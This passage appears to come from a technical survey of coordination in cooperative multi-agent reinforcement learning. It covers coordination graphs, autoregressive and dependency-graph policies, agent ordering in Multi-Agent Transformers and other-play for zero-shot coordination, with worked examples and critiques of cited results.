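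The fifth row is a variant in which each agent computes an error from all its edges and divides it among them. Random search does well here, so scores in the low nineties are not impressive, and on dense graphs the basic edge update is barely better than random search. The tables in the last row are more accurate, but they need 33,792 values on the densest graphs, compared with 440 for the edges. Ties almost never occur with these random payoffs either, so the experiment shows only how well the agents learn payoffs.

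### One network for all the payoffs

Tables become too large when a task has many states, and what one pair of agents learns does not help any other pair. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, replaced the tables with a neural network that all the edges share, so each pair's experience improves the payoffs of every pair. The network takes a summary of what each of the two agents has observed and done, and outputs a payoff for every combination of their actions. The agents run max-plus on these payoffs at every step.

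Böhmer and Whiteson's team tested coordination graphs with eight agents hunting eight prey on a 10×10 grid. Two agents that catch a prey together earn 10, and an agent that tries alone incurs a penalty for the team. As in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, trying to catch prey looks like a bad idea while the other agents are still acting at random. With no penalty, agents that valued only their own actions did as well as agents using a graph, but they failed completely once the penalty reached 1.5. With a penalty of 2, agents using a graph that connected every pair came close to the best possible score in all runs. With a line, ring or star instead, some runs came close and others earned nothing. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the agents that happened to catch prey together early on had no edge between them.

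A shared network can also produce exact ties. Böhmer and colleagues average the network's outputs from the two agents' points of view, so the order in which the agents are listed doesn't matter. If two cars at the crossroads have identical histories, "car 1 crosses, car 2 stops" and "car 1 stops, car 2 crosses" have the same value. Each car's two actions are then tied, and if both cars take the first one in the list, they crash. Giving the network each agent's number as an extra input allows the two values to differ.

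### Choosing the edges

A graph that connects every pair of 15 agents has 105 edges, and the agents send messages along all of them at every step. Most of those messages may be unnecessary. In *Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2013), Zhang and Lesser observe that an agent usually needs to coordinate with only one or two others at a time, and they have agents estimate what they would lose by not coordinating.

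Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, apply this idea to neural payoffs. They measure how much agent $i$'s payoff depends on what agent $j$ does:

$$\zeta_{ij}=\max_{a_i}\ \mathrm{Var}_{a_j}\left[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\right].$$

At the obstacle, robot 1's payoff for going right is −10, −5 or 10, depending on robot 2's action. The variance of these payoffs is about 72, which is higher than for left (39) or straight on (6), so $\zeta_{12}\approx72$. If the payoff from a third robot's lamp is the same whatever robot 1 does, the variance is 0 and the robots can drop that edge. The agents keep a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest variance, and choose them again as the situation changes.

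In one test, 15 sensors tracked three moving targets, and several sensors had to scan the same target at once. Sensors using the sparse graph, with 10% of the edges, scanned more targets than sensors using a fully connected one. The researchers then removed edges from the trained fully connected graph, and its performance did not change, so its payoffs had not been affecting the agents' choices. But the fully connected graph did better in a task where groups of agents had to reach a goal at the same moment. Across six tasks, Wang and colleagues could cut 30% to 90% of the messages.

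Their graphs may still contain cycles, on which max-plus can miss the best joint action. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, therefore allow only graphs without cycles, either separate pairs or trees, so that the agents can always find the best joint action exactly. A tree that connects 21 agents has just 20 edges, which is too few to cover every situation, so the agents choose a new graph at each step. They treat the graph as one more action and look for the one whose best joint action has the highest value:

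$$G=\arg\max_{G'}\ \max_{\mathbf a}\,Q(\mathbf a;G').$$

For trees, this search is only approximate. The agents also have to agree on the graph, since two graphs with equal values can lead to different joint actions.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a single-step game in which agents belong to random groups of three. Each agent that plays B loses 0.5, and a group earns 2.5 if all three of its members play B, but B isn't always available to everyone. With two to seven groups, the agents using trees always earned the best possible return. Agents on a fully connected graph earned little with five or more groups, because max-plus found the best joint action less often as the team grew.

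### Adding constraints

Later work has mostly looked for better ways to choose the edges. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list versions based on groups of agents (2024), the agents' influence on one another (2025) and learned graph structures (2025). They point out that none of these versions handles constraints such as a limit on collisions, which their own June 2026 system can handle.

It learns two values for each pair of agents. One, $Q_{\text{prim}}$, predicts the reward for covering landmarks, and the other, $Q_{\text{cost}}$, predicts a negative reward for collisions. The agents combine them when they act:

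$$Q_{\text{prim}}+\lambda\,Q_{\text{cost}}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the team more careful, and the designer can change it without training the network again.

Changing $\lambda$ can also create ties. In an example from the paper, one action is worth $10-5\lambda$ and another is worth $9-\lambda$. The first is better at $\lambda=0$, the second is better at $\lambda=0.5$, and both are worth 8.75 at $\lambda=0.25$. A team trying to stay just within its collision limit can easily end up at such a point, because that is where a risky plan and a safe plan are equally good. During training, each agent adjusts its own $\lambda$ according to the collisions it observes, but all agents act on the team's average. Otherwise, with $\lambda$ close to 0.25, one agent might follow the risky plan while another followed the safe one.

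The system adds shared noise to the payoffs so that the agents explore together. This noise shrinks over the first 100,000 steps but never disappears during training.

With three agents, one trained model covered 70 to 82% of the landmarks with safety scores of 93 to 99%, depending on $\lambda$. In teams of three to ten, its best settings matched or beat all five competing methods at each level of safety. With ten agents, though, a general-purpose method called MAPPO sometimes covered about as many landmarks, but its results were less consistent. When $\lambda$ was close to zero, the agents collided more and covered fewer landmarks, because several headed for the same one. The collision penalty therefore helps the agents split up, which the coverage reward alone did not achieve. All these results come from one simulated environment.

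### Learning when to coordinate

Agents may need to coordinate in only a few states. Two robots in a building can ignore each other until they approach the same doorway. In *Sparse Cooperative Q-Learning* (2004), an early version of Kok and Vlassis's method, the designer lists in advance the states in which agents must coordinate.

In 2009, Melo and Veloso introduced a way for agents to learn when to coordinate. Each agent learns values for its own actions based on its own position, and has an extra action called "coordinate". If it chooses this action, it receives a small penalty and finds out where the other agent is. It then picks one of its ordinary actions using a second table of values based on both positions. The agent learns the value of "coordinate" in each state as it does for any other action.

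Suppose going through a doorway is worth 10 to a robot if the other robot is elsewhere and −20 if both robots are there, which happens 30% of the time. Waiting is worth 4.

| | Average value |
|---|---|
| **Go through without checking** | $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$ |
| **Wait** | 4 |
| **Check first, at a cost of 1** | $0.7\times10+0.3\times4-1=7.2$ |

The robot learns to check at the doorway but not in an empty corridor, where checking lowers its reward by 1 and changes nothing else. In most states it needs only a small table.

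The second table includes the other agent's position but not its action. If both robots arrive at the doorway together, each can see that one of them should wait, but the table does not settle which. They need a convention, or enough practice that one robot consistently goes first. A later paper, *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions* (Melo and Veloso, 2011), studies how much simpler coordination becomes when the agents know which parts of the task require it.

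### What pairs of agents cannot express

Some payoffs depend on three agents at once and cannot be written as a sum of payoffs for pairs. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the number of agents choosing 1 is even and 0 if it is odd. Four joint actions are optimal: 000, 011, 101 and 110. This is a coordination problem because each agent's two actions both appear in optimal joint actions, and agents that choose by separate fair coin tosses earn 0 half the time.

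Payoffs for pairs of agents cannot add up to the team's real payoff. We can show this by adding the payoffs of the four joint actions with an even number of 1s and subtracting the payoffs of the other four. If a payoff depends on only two agents, the result is always 0, because changing the third agent's action turns an even number of 1s into an odd one without affecting the payoff, so each added term cancels a subtracted one. The result is therefore also 0 for any sum of such payoffs, but it is 4 for the team's real payoff.

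So a graph with only pairwise payoffs must assign the wrong value to at least one joint action, and a single error can make the agents choose badly. If the graph has the correct value for every joint action except 111, the calculation above shows that it must give 111 a value of 4. The agents then choose 111 and receive a reward of 0.

If the agents try all eight joint actions equally often, the best-fitting pairwise payoffs give every joint action a value of 0.5, so the graph doesn't help the agents choose. The lexicographic convention would pick 000, which happens to be optimal. If the team instead earned 1 for an odd number of 1s, the values would be the same but 000 would earn nothing.

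A pairwise graph cannot give the four optimal joint actions the same top value and all the others less, but it can still lead the agents to one of the four. If it gave each agent a small bonus for choosing 0, for example, they would choose 000 every time. Yang and colleagues' game shows that this can be enough in practice. The reward of 2.5 for a group depends on three agents, but a tree can still lead them to the right joint action by rewarding neighbours for choosing the same action, with a slight preference for B.

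The limit may have mattered more in another of Kok and Vlassis's experiments, in which at least three of the four sensors around a target had to focus on it at once. With pairwise payoffs, the sensors earned an average reward of about 28 per episode, while the best policy earned 38 with the same amount of exploration. Learning one table for all eight sensors avoids the limit, but it averaged only 19 because the table has 6,561 joint actions and the sensors had not tried enough of them.

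An edge can connect three or more agents, which lets one table with eight entries hold the even-or-odd payoff exactly. But the tables grow quickly with group size. For eight agents with six actions each, tables for every pair hold 1,008 values per state, tables for every group of three hold 12,096, and a full joint table holds about 1.7 million. Böhmer and colleagues also expect larger groups to need more training data, because methods that value all the agents' actions together learned slowly in their tests.

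Another possibility is to combine the pairwise payoffs in some way other than adding them up. Kang, Wang and colleagues proposed such non-linear coordination graphs in 2022. For the even-or-odd payoff, let $x$ be 1 if agents 1 and 2 choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. The payoff is then

$$1-|x-a_3|,$$

which needs only one pairwise term and agent 3's own action. But variable elimination and max-plus rely on the payoffs being a sum, so they no longer work directly. Kang and colleagues' exact method has to check many different cases, up to twice as many for each unit added to the network that combines the payoffs. Their faster method guarantees only a joint action that is the best among similar ones.

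With either remedy, the graph can represent the four optimal joint actions correctly. They then tie exactly, so the agents still need a way to choose one. If the agents choose in turn, the first two can choose freely, and the third must make the number of 1s even.

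## Letting agents choose in turn

Three agents that need an even number of 1s can break their tie without a convention if agent 3 sees what agents 1 and 2 have chosen. The announcing procedure described earlier does this by working out each reply from a table of joint values. Agents can also learn a policy that takes other agents' choices as an input. Such a policy is action-dependent, and it is autoregressive if each agent's choice depends on the choices of all the agents before it.

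### A joint policy as a sequence of choices

By the chain rule of probability, any joint policy is a product of individual choices, each depending on the earlier ones:

$$\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)=\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s,a_1)\cdots\pi_n(a_n\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}).$$

Suppose the robots at the obstacle should go left together half the time and right together the other half. Robot 1 tosses a coin to choose a direction, and robot 2 always copies its choice. No pair of separate policies can produce this behaviour, because two independent coin tosses would sometimes send the robots in different directions.

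To see how a sequence breaks a tie, suppose agent $i$ knows the joint Q-function and the first $i-1$ choices. It picks

$$a_i\in\arg\max_{a_i}\ \max_{a_{i+1},\dots,a_n}Q^*(s,a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

The inner maximum covers only the agents that have yet to choose. Robot 1 still finds left and right equally good and takes either. If it goes left, robot 2 compares 10 for left, −5 for straight on and 0 for right, so it no longer faces a tie. The same holds with more agents, as it does when agents announce their choices.

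Choosing in turn also keeps the network's output small. Ten agents with three actions each make ten choices among three options, whereas a single controller would choose among 59,049 joint actions.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how many of the tied joint actions a team can learn. Four agents each picked a number from 1 to 4 and scored only if all four numbers differed, which makes 24 of the 256 joint actions optimal. Agents with separate policies always settled on one of the 24, while agents with an autoregressive policy learned to play all of them. Learning all 24 is useful if the designer wants variety, but one is enough to earn the full reward.

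### Two drones out of five

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, make a stronger case for dependent choices. They argue that independent policies cannot enforce some kinds of coordination at all, however well the agents learn. In their example, exactly two of five drones must climb to relay a signal. If each drone climbs with probability $p$, the team succeeds with probability

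$$\binom52p^2(1-p)^3.$$

The best choice is $p=0.4$, which gives 0.3456, so the team fails about 65% of the time.

This is correct for drones that all use the same probability. But if the drones are numbered, drones 1 and 2 can always climb while the other three stay down. The team then succeeds every time, without any drone seeing what another has chosen. The loss in the example therefore comes from giving every drone an identical policy.

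Fu and colleagues separate the two causes in a game that gives a reward of 1 if two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Agents that share one policy average at most 0.5, whereas agents with separate policies can learn to get 1. In a longer version, two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time. A shared policy scored −0.64 on average. Separate policies and a shared policy that took the agent's number as an input both scored −0.48, the best possible. On one StarCraft map where five soldiers fight six, adding the agent's number raised the win rate from 35% to 89%, though it made little difference on several other maps.

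The same point applies to Gupta and colleagues' proof. They start with two agents that score 1 for matching, and acknowledge that separate fixed choices reach the optimum. To create a gap, they add a hidden bit that neither agent can see and reward the team only if both actions match it. Separate policies then score at most ½, while a policy that knows the bit scores 1. But a single controller with only the agents' information would also score ½, so the gap measures the value of seeing the bit.

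Their other theorems compare probability distributions. If exactly one drone should climb and each should do so equally often, separate policies cannot match that distribution, but they can still earn the full reward by always sending drone 1. Sharing the work evenly may matter, for instance to spare drone 1's battery, but separate policies could also do this with a random seed known to all the drones.

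If all agents share the same history, some deterministic joint policy is optimal. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves this by working backward from the last step. The result holds because an average over joint actions can never exceed the best of them. A deterministic joint policy splits into one fixed choice per agent, so separate policies can reach the optimum, and letting agents correlate their choices cannot raise it.

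### What changes when agents have private information

Fixed choices fail when the right joint action depends on something that only one agent knows. Suppose two drones each know only their own battery level, a random number between 0 and 1, and only the one with the fuller battery should climb.

| What the drones can do | Best rule | Success |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose separately** | each climbs if its level is above ½ | 50% |
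| **Choose in turn** | drone 1 climbs if its level is above ½, and drone 2 does the opposite | 75% |
| **Share both levels first** | the drone with the higher level climbs | 100% |

Always sending drone 1 also succeeds half the time, so numbering the drones doesn't help. Choosing in turn ensures that exactly one drone climbs, and the team fails only when drone 1 guesses wrong about which battery is fuller. Once both drones know both levels, they no longer need to see each other's choices unless the levels are exactly equal.

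Gupta and colleagues' main experiment is a larger version with six agents, each of which sees a private signal. The team scores 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest signals act, and −1 otherwise. If each agent acts whenever its signal is above ⅔, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time, the highest rate possible with a common threshold. If the same two agents always acted, the team would succeed one time in 15.

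Their method, also called Action-Graph Policies, works in four steps:

1. A shared network encodes every possible action of every agent together with that agent's observation. Six agents with two actions each give 12 items.
2. Attention layers let each item draw on all the others, so that the network can learn which actions fit together.
3. The network averages the results for each agent's actions into a summary for that agent.
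4. Each agent values its actions using its own observation and its summary, and all agents act at once.

No agent sees what another has chosen, but the summaries depend on all six signals, so the agents have the information they need to work out who should act. The method succeeded in 95.7% of test games. The alternatives ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for Deep Coordination Graphs, the method by Böhmer and colleagues. QMIX learns values for each agent's own actions and combines them into a team value that never falls when one of them rises. In a variant that also penalised two agents with similar signals for both acting, the new method succeeded about 96% of the time and the alternatives did worse than in the first game. The paper's abstract reports 80–95% for the new method and 10–25% for the alternatives, which understates the alternatives' results in the first game.

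When the researchers removed the links between different agents' actions, success fell to about the level of independent learners. The links therefore matter, but they could help either by relating the actions to one another or simply by passing on the signals. Testing independent learners that can see all six signals would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include this test.

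The method also has trouble with the example that motivates it. Like deep coordination graphs, it uses the same network weights for every agent, so five drones with identical observations can again reach at most 0.3456 unless their inputs differ in some other way.

On six standard tasks in which simulated agents move and communicate, the method finished with the highest average return every time.

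### Why dependence can help agents learn

If separate policies can be optimal, the case for dependent ones rests on whether they make the optimum easier to find. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn by policy gradient, repeatedly adjusting their action probabilities in the direction that raises the team's return. With separate policies, these agents can stop at an inferior equilibrium.

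In the penalty game with $k=-100$, for instance, both agents drift toward b while they explore. If agent 2 can see agent 1's choice, it has three simpler problems, one for each of agent 1's actions, and it learns to answer a with a, b with b and c with c. Actions a, b and c are then worth 10, 2 and 10 to agent 1, so it has no reason to stay with b. It may choose either a or c, and agent 2 will match it.

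But agent 1 has to keep trying a or c until agent 2 has learned the reply. Chen and Zhang's proof that fully dependent policies converge to an optimum likewise assumes that every combination of earlier choices keeps occurring in every state. It also assumes that the agents' policies settle down and that the learning rate is small enough. If each agent sees only some of the others' choices, or if some combinations stop occurring, Chen and Zhang prove only that the team reaches an equilibrium.

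Their practical system learns which agents should depend on which, then removes these dependencies as training goes on. By the end, agents can act with few messages or none, and they have to settle any tie within their separate policies.

Fu and colleagues found that autoregressive policies learn more slowly than separate ones, particularly in large teams. They recommend agent-specific policies for the highest reward and suggest autoregressive ones for teams that should show varied behaviour.

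### Action dependency graphs

Seeing every earlier choice is often unnecessary. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, represent the dependencies as a graph with an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $i$ sees $j$'s action before choosing. The arrows must not form a loop, or some agents would wait for one another forever. If $P(i)$ is the set of agents that $i$ sees, the joint policy is

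$$\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^n\pi_i\big(a_i\mid s,\mathbf a_{P(i)}\big).$$

With no arrows, the policies are separate. With an arrow from every agent to every later one, the policy is autoregressive.

Ding and colleagues ask how many arrows a team needs if its joint Q-function splits into pairwise payoffs on a coordination graph. Number the agents in the order in which they choose. The condition is

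$$P(i)=N_c(\{i,i+1,\dots,n\}),$$

where $N_c$ of a group means the agents outside the group that share a payoff with someone in it. In words, agent $i$ must see the choice of every earlier agent that shares a payoff with agent $i$ or with anyone choosing later.

The four traffic lights at the corners of a block form a ring, with roads joining lights 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. If they choose in numerical order, the condition gives:

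| Light | Must see | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | nobody | it chooses first |
| **2** | 1 | they share a road |
| **3** | 1, 2 | it shares a road with light 1, and light 4 shares one with light 2 |
| **4** | 2, 3 | it shares a road with each |

Light 4 can ignore light 1 because no road joins them. Light 3 has to see light 2 for the same reason that variable elimination adds an edge between them.

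The reduction is small for four lights, from six arrows to five. A ring of 20 lights needs 37 arrows instead of 190. If each light has two actions, the last light needs a reply to four combinations of earlier lights' actions instead of 524,288.

Fewer arrows are enough because agent $i$ can see every earlier choice that affects the payoffs involving itself or later agents. The other payoffs involve only agents that have already chosen, so they are fixed by the time agent $i$ chooses. Agent $i$ therefore has the information it needs to find the best continuation. Ding and colleagues prove that the team is optimal if each agent, given how the others behave, takes the best action for every combination of choices it might see. The arrows follow the same logic as variable elimination run backward, so the order of the agents again determines how many are needed.

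The condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose agent 1 shares payoffs with agents 2 and 3, agent 2 with agent 4, and agent 3 with agent 5. The condition requires agent 3 to see agent 2's choice, because agent 4 chooses after agent 3 and shares a payoff with agent 2. But once agent 1 has chosen, the branch with agents 2 and 4 has no effect on the branch with agents 3 and 5, so agent 3 doesn't need to see agent 2's choice.

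### Three agents in a line

Ding and colleagues illustrate the theorem with agents 1, 2 and 3 in a line, each choosing 0 or 1. Each neighbouring pair earns 1 if both choose 0 and 0.6 if both choose 1. Suppose a mismatched pair earns nothing. "All 0" is worth 2 in total and "all 1" is worth 1.2.

With separate policies, a team playing "all 1" is stuck, because the total drops to 0.6 if agent 1 switches alone and to 0 if agent 2 does.

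If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, both learn to copy what they see. Agent 1 then switches to 0, because the others follow and the total rises from 1.2 to 2. If "all 1" were also worth 2, agent 1 could pick either action and the others would still copy it.

It matters which agents see which earlier choices. Suppose agents 1 and 3 choose without seeing each other, and agent 2 sees both. Agent 2 plays 1 if both play 1, and plays 0 otherwise. If agent 1 alone switches to 0, agent 2 switches too, but then mismatches agent 3, and the total falls to 1. Agent 3 faces the same loss if it switches alone, so the team stays at 1.2. The condition rules out this graph because agents 1 and 3 both share payoffs with agent 2, so whichever of them chooses later must see the other's choice.

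Ding and colleagues also give a learning procedure in which agents take turns improving their replies, and they prove that it reaches an optimum when the graph meets the condition. The proof assumes that each agent always has a single best reply, because with ties the agents might switch back and forth forever between equally good policies. For practical use, they suggest that an agent keep its current action as long as no other action is better, as agents do in Distributed Q-learning.

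In experiments on games with pairwise payoffs, covering stars, rings, trees and meshes, teams reached the optimum with either the reduced set of arrows or all of them. Teams with no arrows often settled on a worse result. Learning steps took longer with all the arrows than with the reduced set.

The results were weaker in more realistic tasks. On a simulated 3×3 grid of traffic lights, where each light saw only its own junction, agents with arrows learned faster but ended up only slightly ahead. On a hard StarCraft map called MMM2, the researchers had to make up a coordination graph because the true one is unknown. QMIX did better with a sparse set of arrows and worse with the full set, possibly because the full set needs more training data.

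### Whether the order matters

If every agent sees all the earlier choices and knows the exact joint Q-values, any order leads to an optimum, but the order may affect which one. Suppose each robot at the obstacle breaks its tie by picking the action that would do best against a partner that goes left or right with equal probability. This action is left for robot 1 and right for robot 2, so both go left if robot 1 chooses first and right if robot 2 does.

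Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse*, give a version of this result for learned policies. They prove that the best performance an autoregressive policy can reach is the same in every order, which is right if the network can represent any reply to any earlier choices. Their proposition also states that one network with fixed weights produces the same joint behaviour in every order, which isn't true in general. For example, if a network sends whichever agent chooses first left and the other right, reversing the order swaps the agents' actions.

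Zhao and colleagues built their system on the Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022. A transformer is the type of network behind language models. The Multi-Agent Transformer produces a joint action one agent at a time, just as a language model writes text one word at a time. One part of the network, the encoder, reads all the agents' observations, and another, the decoder, outputs each agent's action using the earlier agents' actions as input.

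Its training relies on splitting the team's gain among the agents in order. An action's advantage is how much it raises the reward the team expects. If both robots have been choosing left or right by coin toss, the team expects 2.5. If robot 1 goes left, the expected reward rises to 5, an advantage of 2.5. If robot 2 then also goes left, it rises to 10, an advantage of 5. The two advantages add up to the team's gain of 7.5. So if each agent finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier agents' choices, the team improves.

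The sum of the advantages is the same in any order, but the individual advantages, which the agents learn from, are not. If robot 1 tries right first, its advantage is −2.5, and robot 2's choice of right then earns 10. Robot 1's advantage is negative even though the outcome is equally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly lists the order of the agents as a key choice in designing such models.

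Two systems from 2025 learn the order in which agents choose. *PMAT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a network that scores each agent from the encoder's output. During training, the system draws the order at random, one agent at a time, and agents with higher scores are more likely to come early. After training, it ranks the agents by score. The aim is for agents with important information to commit first. In simulated football, for example, a player with a clear shot decides to shoot, and the player with the ball then decides to pass.

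In *AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025), the decoder outputs an action and predicts which agent should choose next. The designer picks only the first agent.

| Task and measure | Learned order | Multi-Agent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hu and colleagues: StarCraft, 10 against 11, win rate** | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| **Hu and colleagues: StarCraft, MMM2, win rate** | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| **Hu and colleagues: football counterattack, score** | 0.899 | 0.780 |
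| **Takayama and Fujita: six-joint running robot, reward** | 13,686 | 11,970 |

Hu and colleagues found the larger StarCraft gain on MMM2, where the units have different abilities. Their learned order also beat a random order, and the random order made results less stable. For the running robot, in which each joint is an agent, Takayama and Fujita found that a fixed order from the back leg to the front beat the opposite order throughout training, and that a learned order did better than either.

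These gains are modest next to the effect of other settings, which differed between Hu and colleagues' tests and Takayama and Fujita's. When Takayama and Fujita tuned the ordinary Multi-Agent Transformer, its reward on the running robot rose to 12,778. The remaining gap to the learned order, about 900, is smaller than the learned order's standard deviation across runs (1,286). On their StarCraft maps, nearly every method reached a median win rate of 100%, and on one map the ordinary version was ahead for much of training. On MMM2, the ordinary version won 75% of battles in Hu and colleagues' tests but averaged over 97% across the better half of Takayama and Fujita's evaluations.

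None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tie-breaking. Later agents see the earlier choices whichever order the team uses, so every version can break a tie. The differences probably come from how quickly the agents learn good replies and from which agent's choice the others can build on.

### Delay, messages and simulating the sequence

Agents that choose in turn must wait for those before them. If choosing and transmitting the choice takes each agent 20 milliseconds, ten cars need a fifth of a second to settle a joint action, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. If each agent's choice depends on all the earlier ones, every agent but the last must either broadcast its choice or send it separately to each later agent. Sending the choices separately takes 45 messages for ten agents.

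A sparse dependency graph reduces both the number of rounds and the number of messages, though how much depends on its shape. If one agent shares payoffs with nine others that don't affect each other, it chooses first and the nine then choose at the same time, which takes two rounds and nine messages. If 20 lights in a ring choose in order around it, every light after the first still waits for the one before it.

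The Multi-Agent Transformer avoids most of the delay in training, because the actions are already recorded and it can process all the agents in parallel, but it has to generate the actions one by one when the team acts. Zhao and colleagues still found the approach practical for large teams, since its computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. With 256 or more agents, the other learned methods achieved only 7 to 15% of its performance. Action-Graph Policies avoid the delay entirely, but their attention layers compare every pair of possible actions, so 100 agents with ten actions each need a million comparisons per layer.

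Agents can avoid sending messages if each one computes the choices of the agents before it. Agent 5, for example, works out what agents 1 to 4 will do, then makes its own choice. For ten agents this takes 55 computations instead of ten, but all the agents can start at once. As with separate copies of variable elimination, the results are guaranteed to agree only if every agent uses the same network, order, inputs and random numbers.

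If the policy is deterministic and the agents share a view of the state, this simulation amounts to a convention like the lexicographic one. Agent 1's choice is a function of the state, so agent 2's reply is too, and so on. After training, the designer could therefore turn the sequence into separate policies that need no messages or waiting. The dependence between agents would then have served only to help them learn.

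An agent can't simulate another agent's choice if that choice depends on private information. In the battery example, drone 2 doesn't know drone 1's battery level, so it has to wait for the message. From the message, it learns both what drone 1 will do and whether drone 1's battery is more than half full.

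## Breaking ties with partners trained separately

Agents that train together can break ties through a shared rule or through practice together. An agent that meets a partner from a different training run may have neither. Suppose two teams learn the obstacle task separately. Team A learns to go left, team B learns to go right, and each receives a reward of 10. If robot 1 from team A then drives with robot 2 from team B, they break the formation and receive 0. If robot 1 from team B drives with robot 2 from team A, they crash and receive −10.

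Self-play measures how well agents do with the partners they trained with, and cross-play measures how well they do with partners from a separate run. If $J$ is the expected return and $\pi^A$ and $\pi^B$ are the joint policies of two runs, then

$$\text{self-play}=J(\pi^A_1,\pi^A_2),\qquad \text{cross-play}=\tfrac12\left[J(\pi^A_1,\pi^B_2)+J(\pi^B_1,\pi^A_2)\right].$$

The two teams score 10 in self-play and −5 in cross-play. If every run is equally likely to settle on left or right, two runs agree half the time, so cross-play averages 2.5. Two robots that each chose a side at random would average the same, even though the trained robots play perfectly with their own partners.

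The lexicographic convention works only if both teams order robots and actions the same way, which separate designers cannot count on. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies designers who can agree on a learning algorithm but not on names for states and actions. The agents must coordinate the first time they meet, so they cannot learn a convention by repeated play.

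### When avoiding a tie is better than breaking it

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a one-round game in which two agents each choose among three actions, here called X, Y and Z:

| | X₂ | Y₂ | Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Y₁** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Z₁** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that maximise their self-play score learn either to both play X or to both play Y, and earn 2. When an agent that learned X is paired with one that learned Y, they earn −2, so the average cross-play score over many runs is 0. An agent that plays Z earns 1 with any partner.

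If the partner plays X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise, playing X has an expected reward of $2p-2(1-p)=4p-2$. This exceeds the reward of 1 for playing Z only if $p$ is above ¾. An agent should therefore play X or Y only when it is more than 75% sure that its partner will play the same action, and otherwise play Z, which gives half the optimal reward.

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the rewards and rules unchanged. Here, exchanging the names X and Y for both agents produces the same table. The exchange turns "both X" into "both Y", so an agent that knows only the table has no reason to prefer one to the other. It leaves "both Z" unchanged, so two agents trained separately can each work out that they should play Z. A policy is symmetry-equivariant if no symmetry of the game changes it. "Both Z" is such a policy, but "both X" breaks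 the symmetry.

The obstacle also has a symmetry, but a less obvious one. The table stays the same if left and right are exchanged and the two robots also change places. Exchanging left and right alone would swap the outcomes worth 0 and −10. There is no equivalent of Z, because going straight on earns at most −5. The best symmetry-equivariant policy is the equilibrium in which both robots choose at random, which averages 3.33. So partners trained separately cannot always avoid a tie, and in this one they lose two thirds of the reward without shared labels.

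### Other-play

Other-play, the method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced, changes what the agents maximise. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose policy has gone through a random symmetry $\phi$:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

The designer supplies the list of symmetries, and $\phi$ is equally likely to be any of them, including the one that changes nothing. In the game above, "both X" becomes "one X, one Y" half the time, so its other-play score is $\tfrac12(2-2)=0$. "Both Z" scores 1, so the agents learn to play it.

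This score equals the cross-play score the policy would get if every training run broke the symmetries at random. Relabelling both agents in the same way never changes the return, so randomly relabelling one agent has the same effect as randomly relabelling each agent independently.

In practice, the designer runs an ordinary self-play algorithm but randomly relabels the game for each agent separately in every episode. The agents then cannot learn a convention such as "always left", because the action labelled "left" for one agent may have a different label for the other.

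Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two agents each pull one and score only if they pull the same one. If every lever gives a reward of 1, agents trained separately can only guess, and they score 0.1 on average. Lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 lets them both choose it and score 0.9, because it is the only lever they can tell apart from the others. Agents trained by self-play scored 1 with the partners they trained with and almost nothing with others, while other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

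Unlike Z, the 0.9 lever is good only if the partner has reasoned the same way. A partner trained by ordinary self-play will pull one of the levers with a reward of 1, so an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets no reward.

The larger test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players give a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so the researchers used permutations of the colours as the symmetries. They trained 12 teams with each method, starting from a strong self-play algorithm, and also tried adding a task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable.

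| | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play algorithm** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores are almost the same in every row, so a designer who looked only at them would miss the problem. Card prediction is unrelated to symmetries, yet it helped slightly more than other-play. It probably steers agents toward hints that give true information about the cards and away from private codes.

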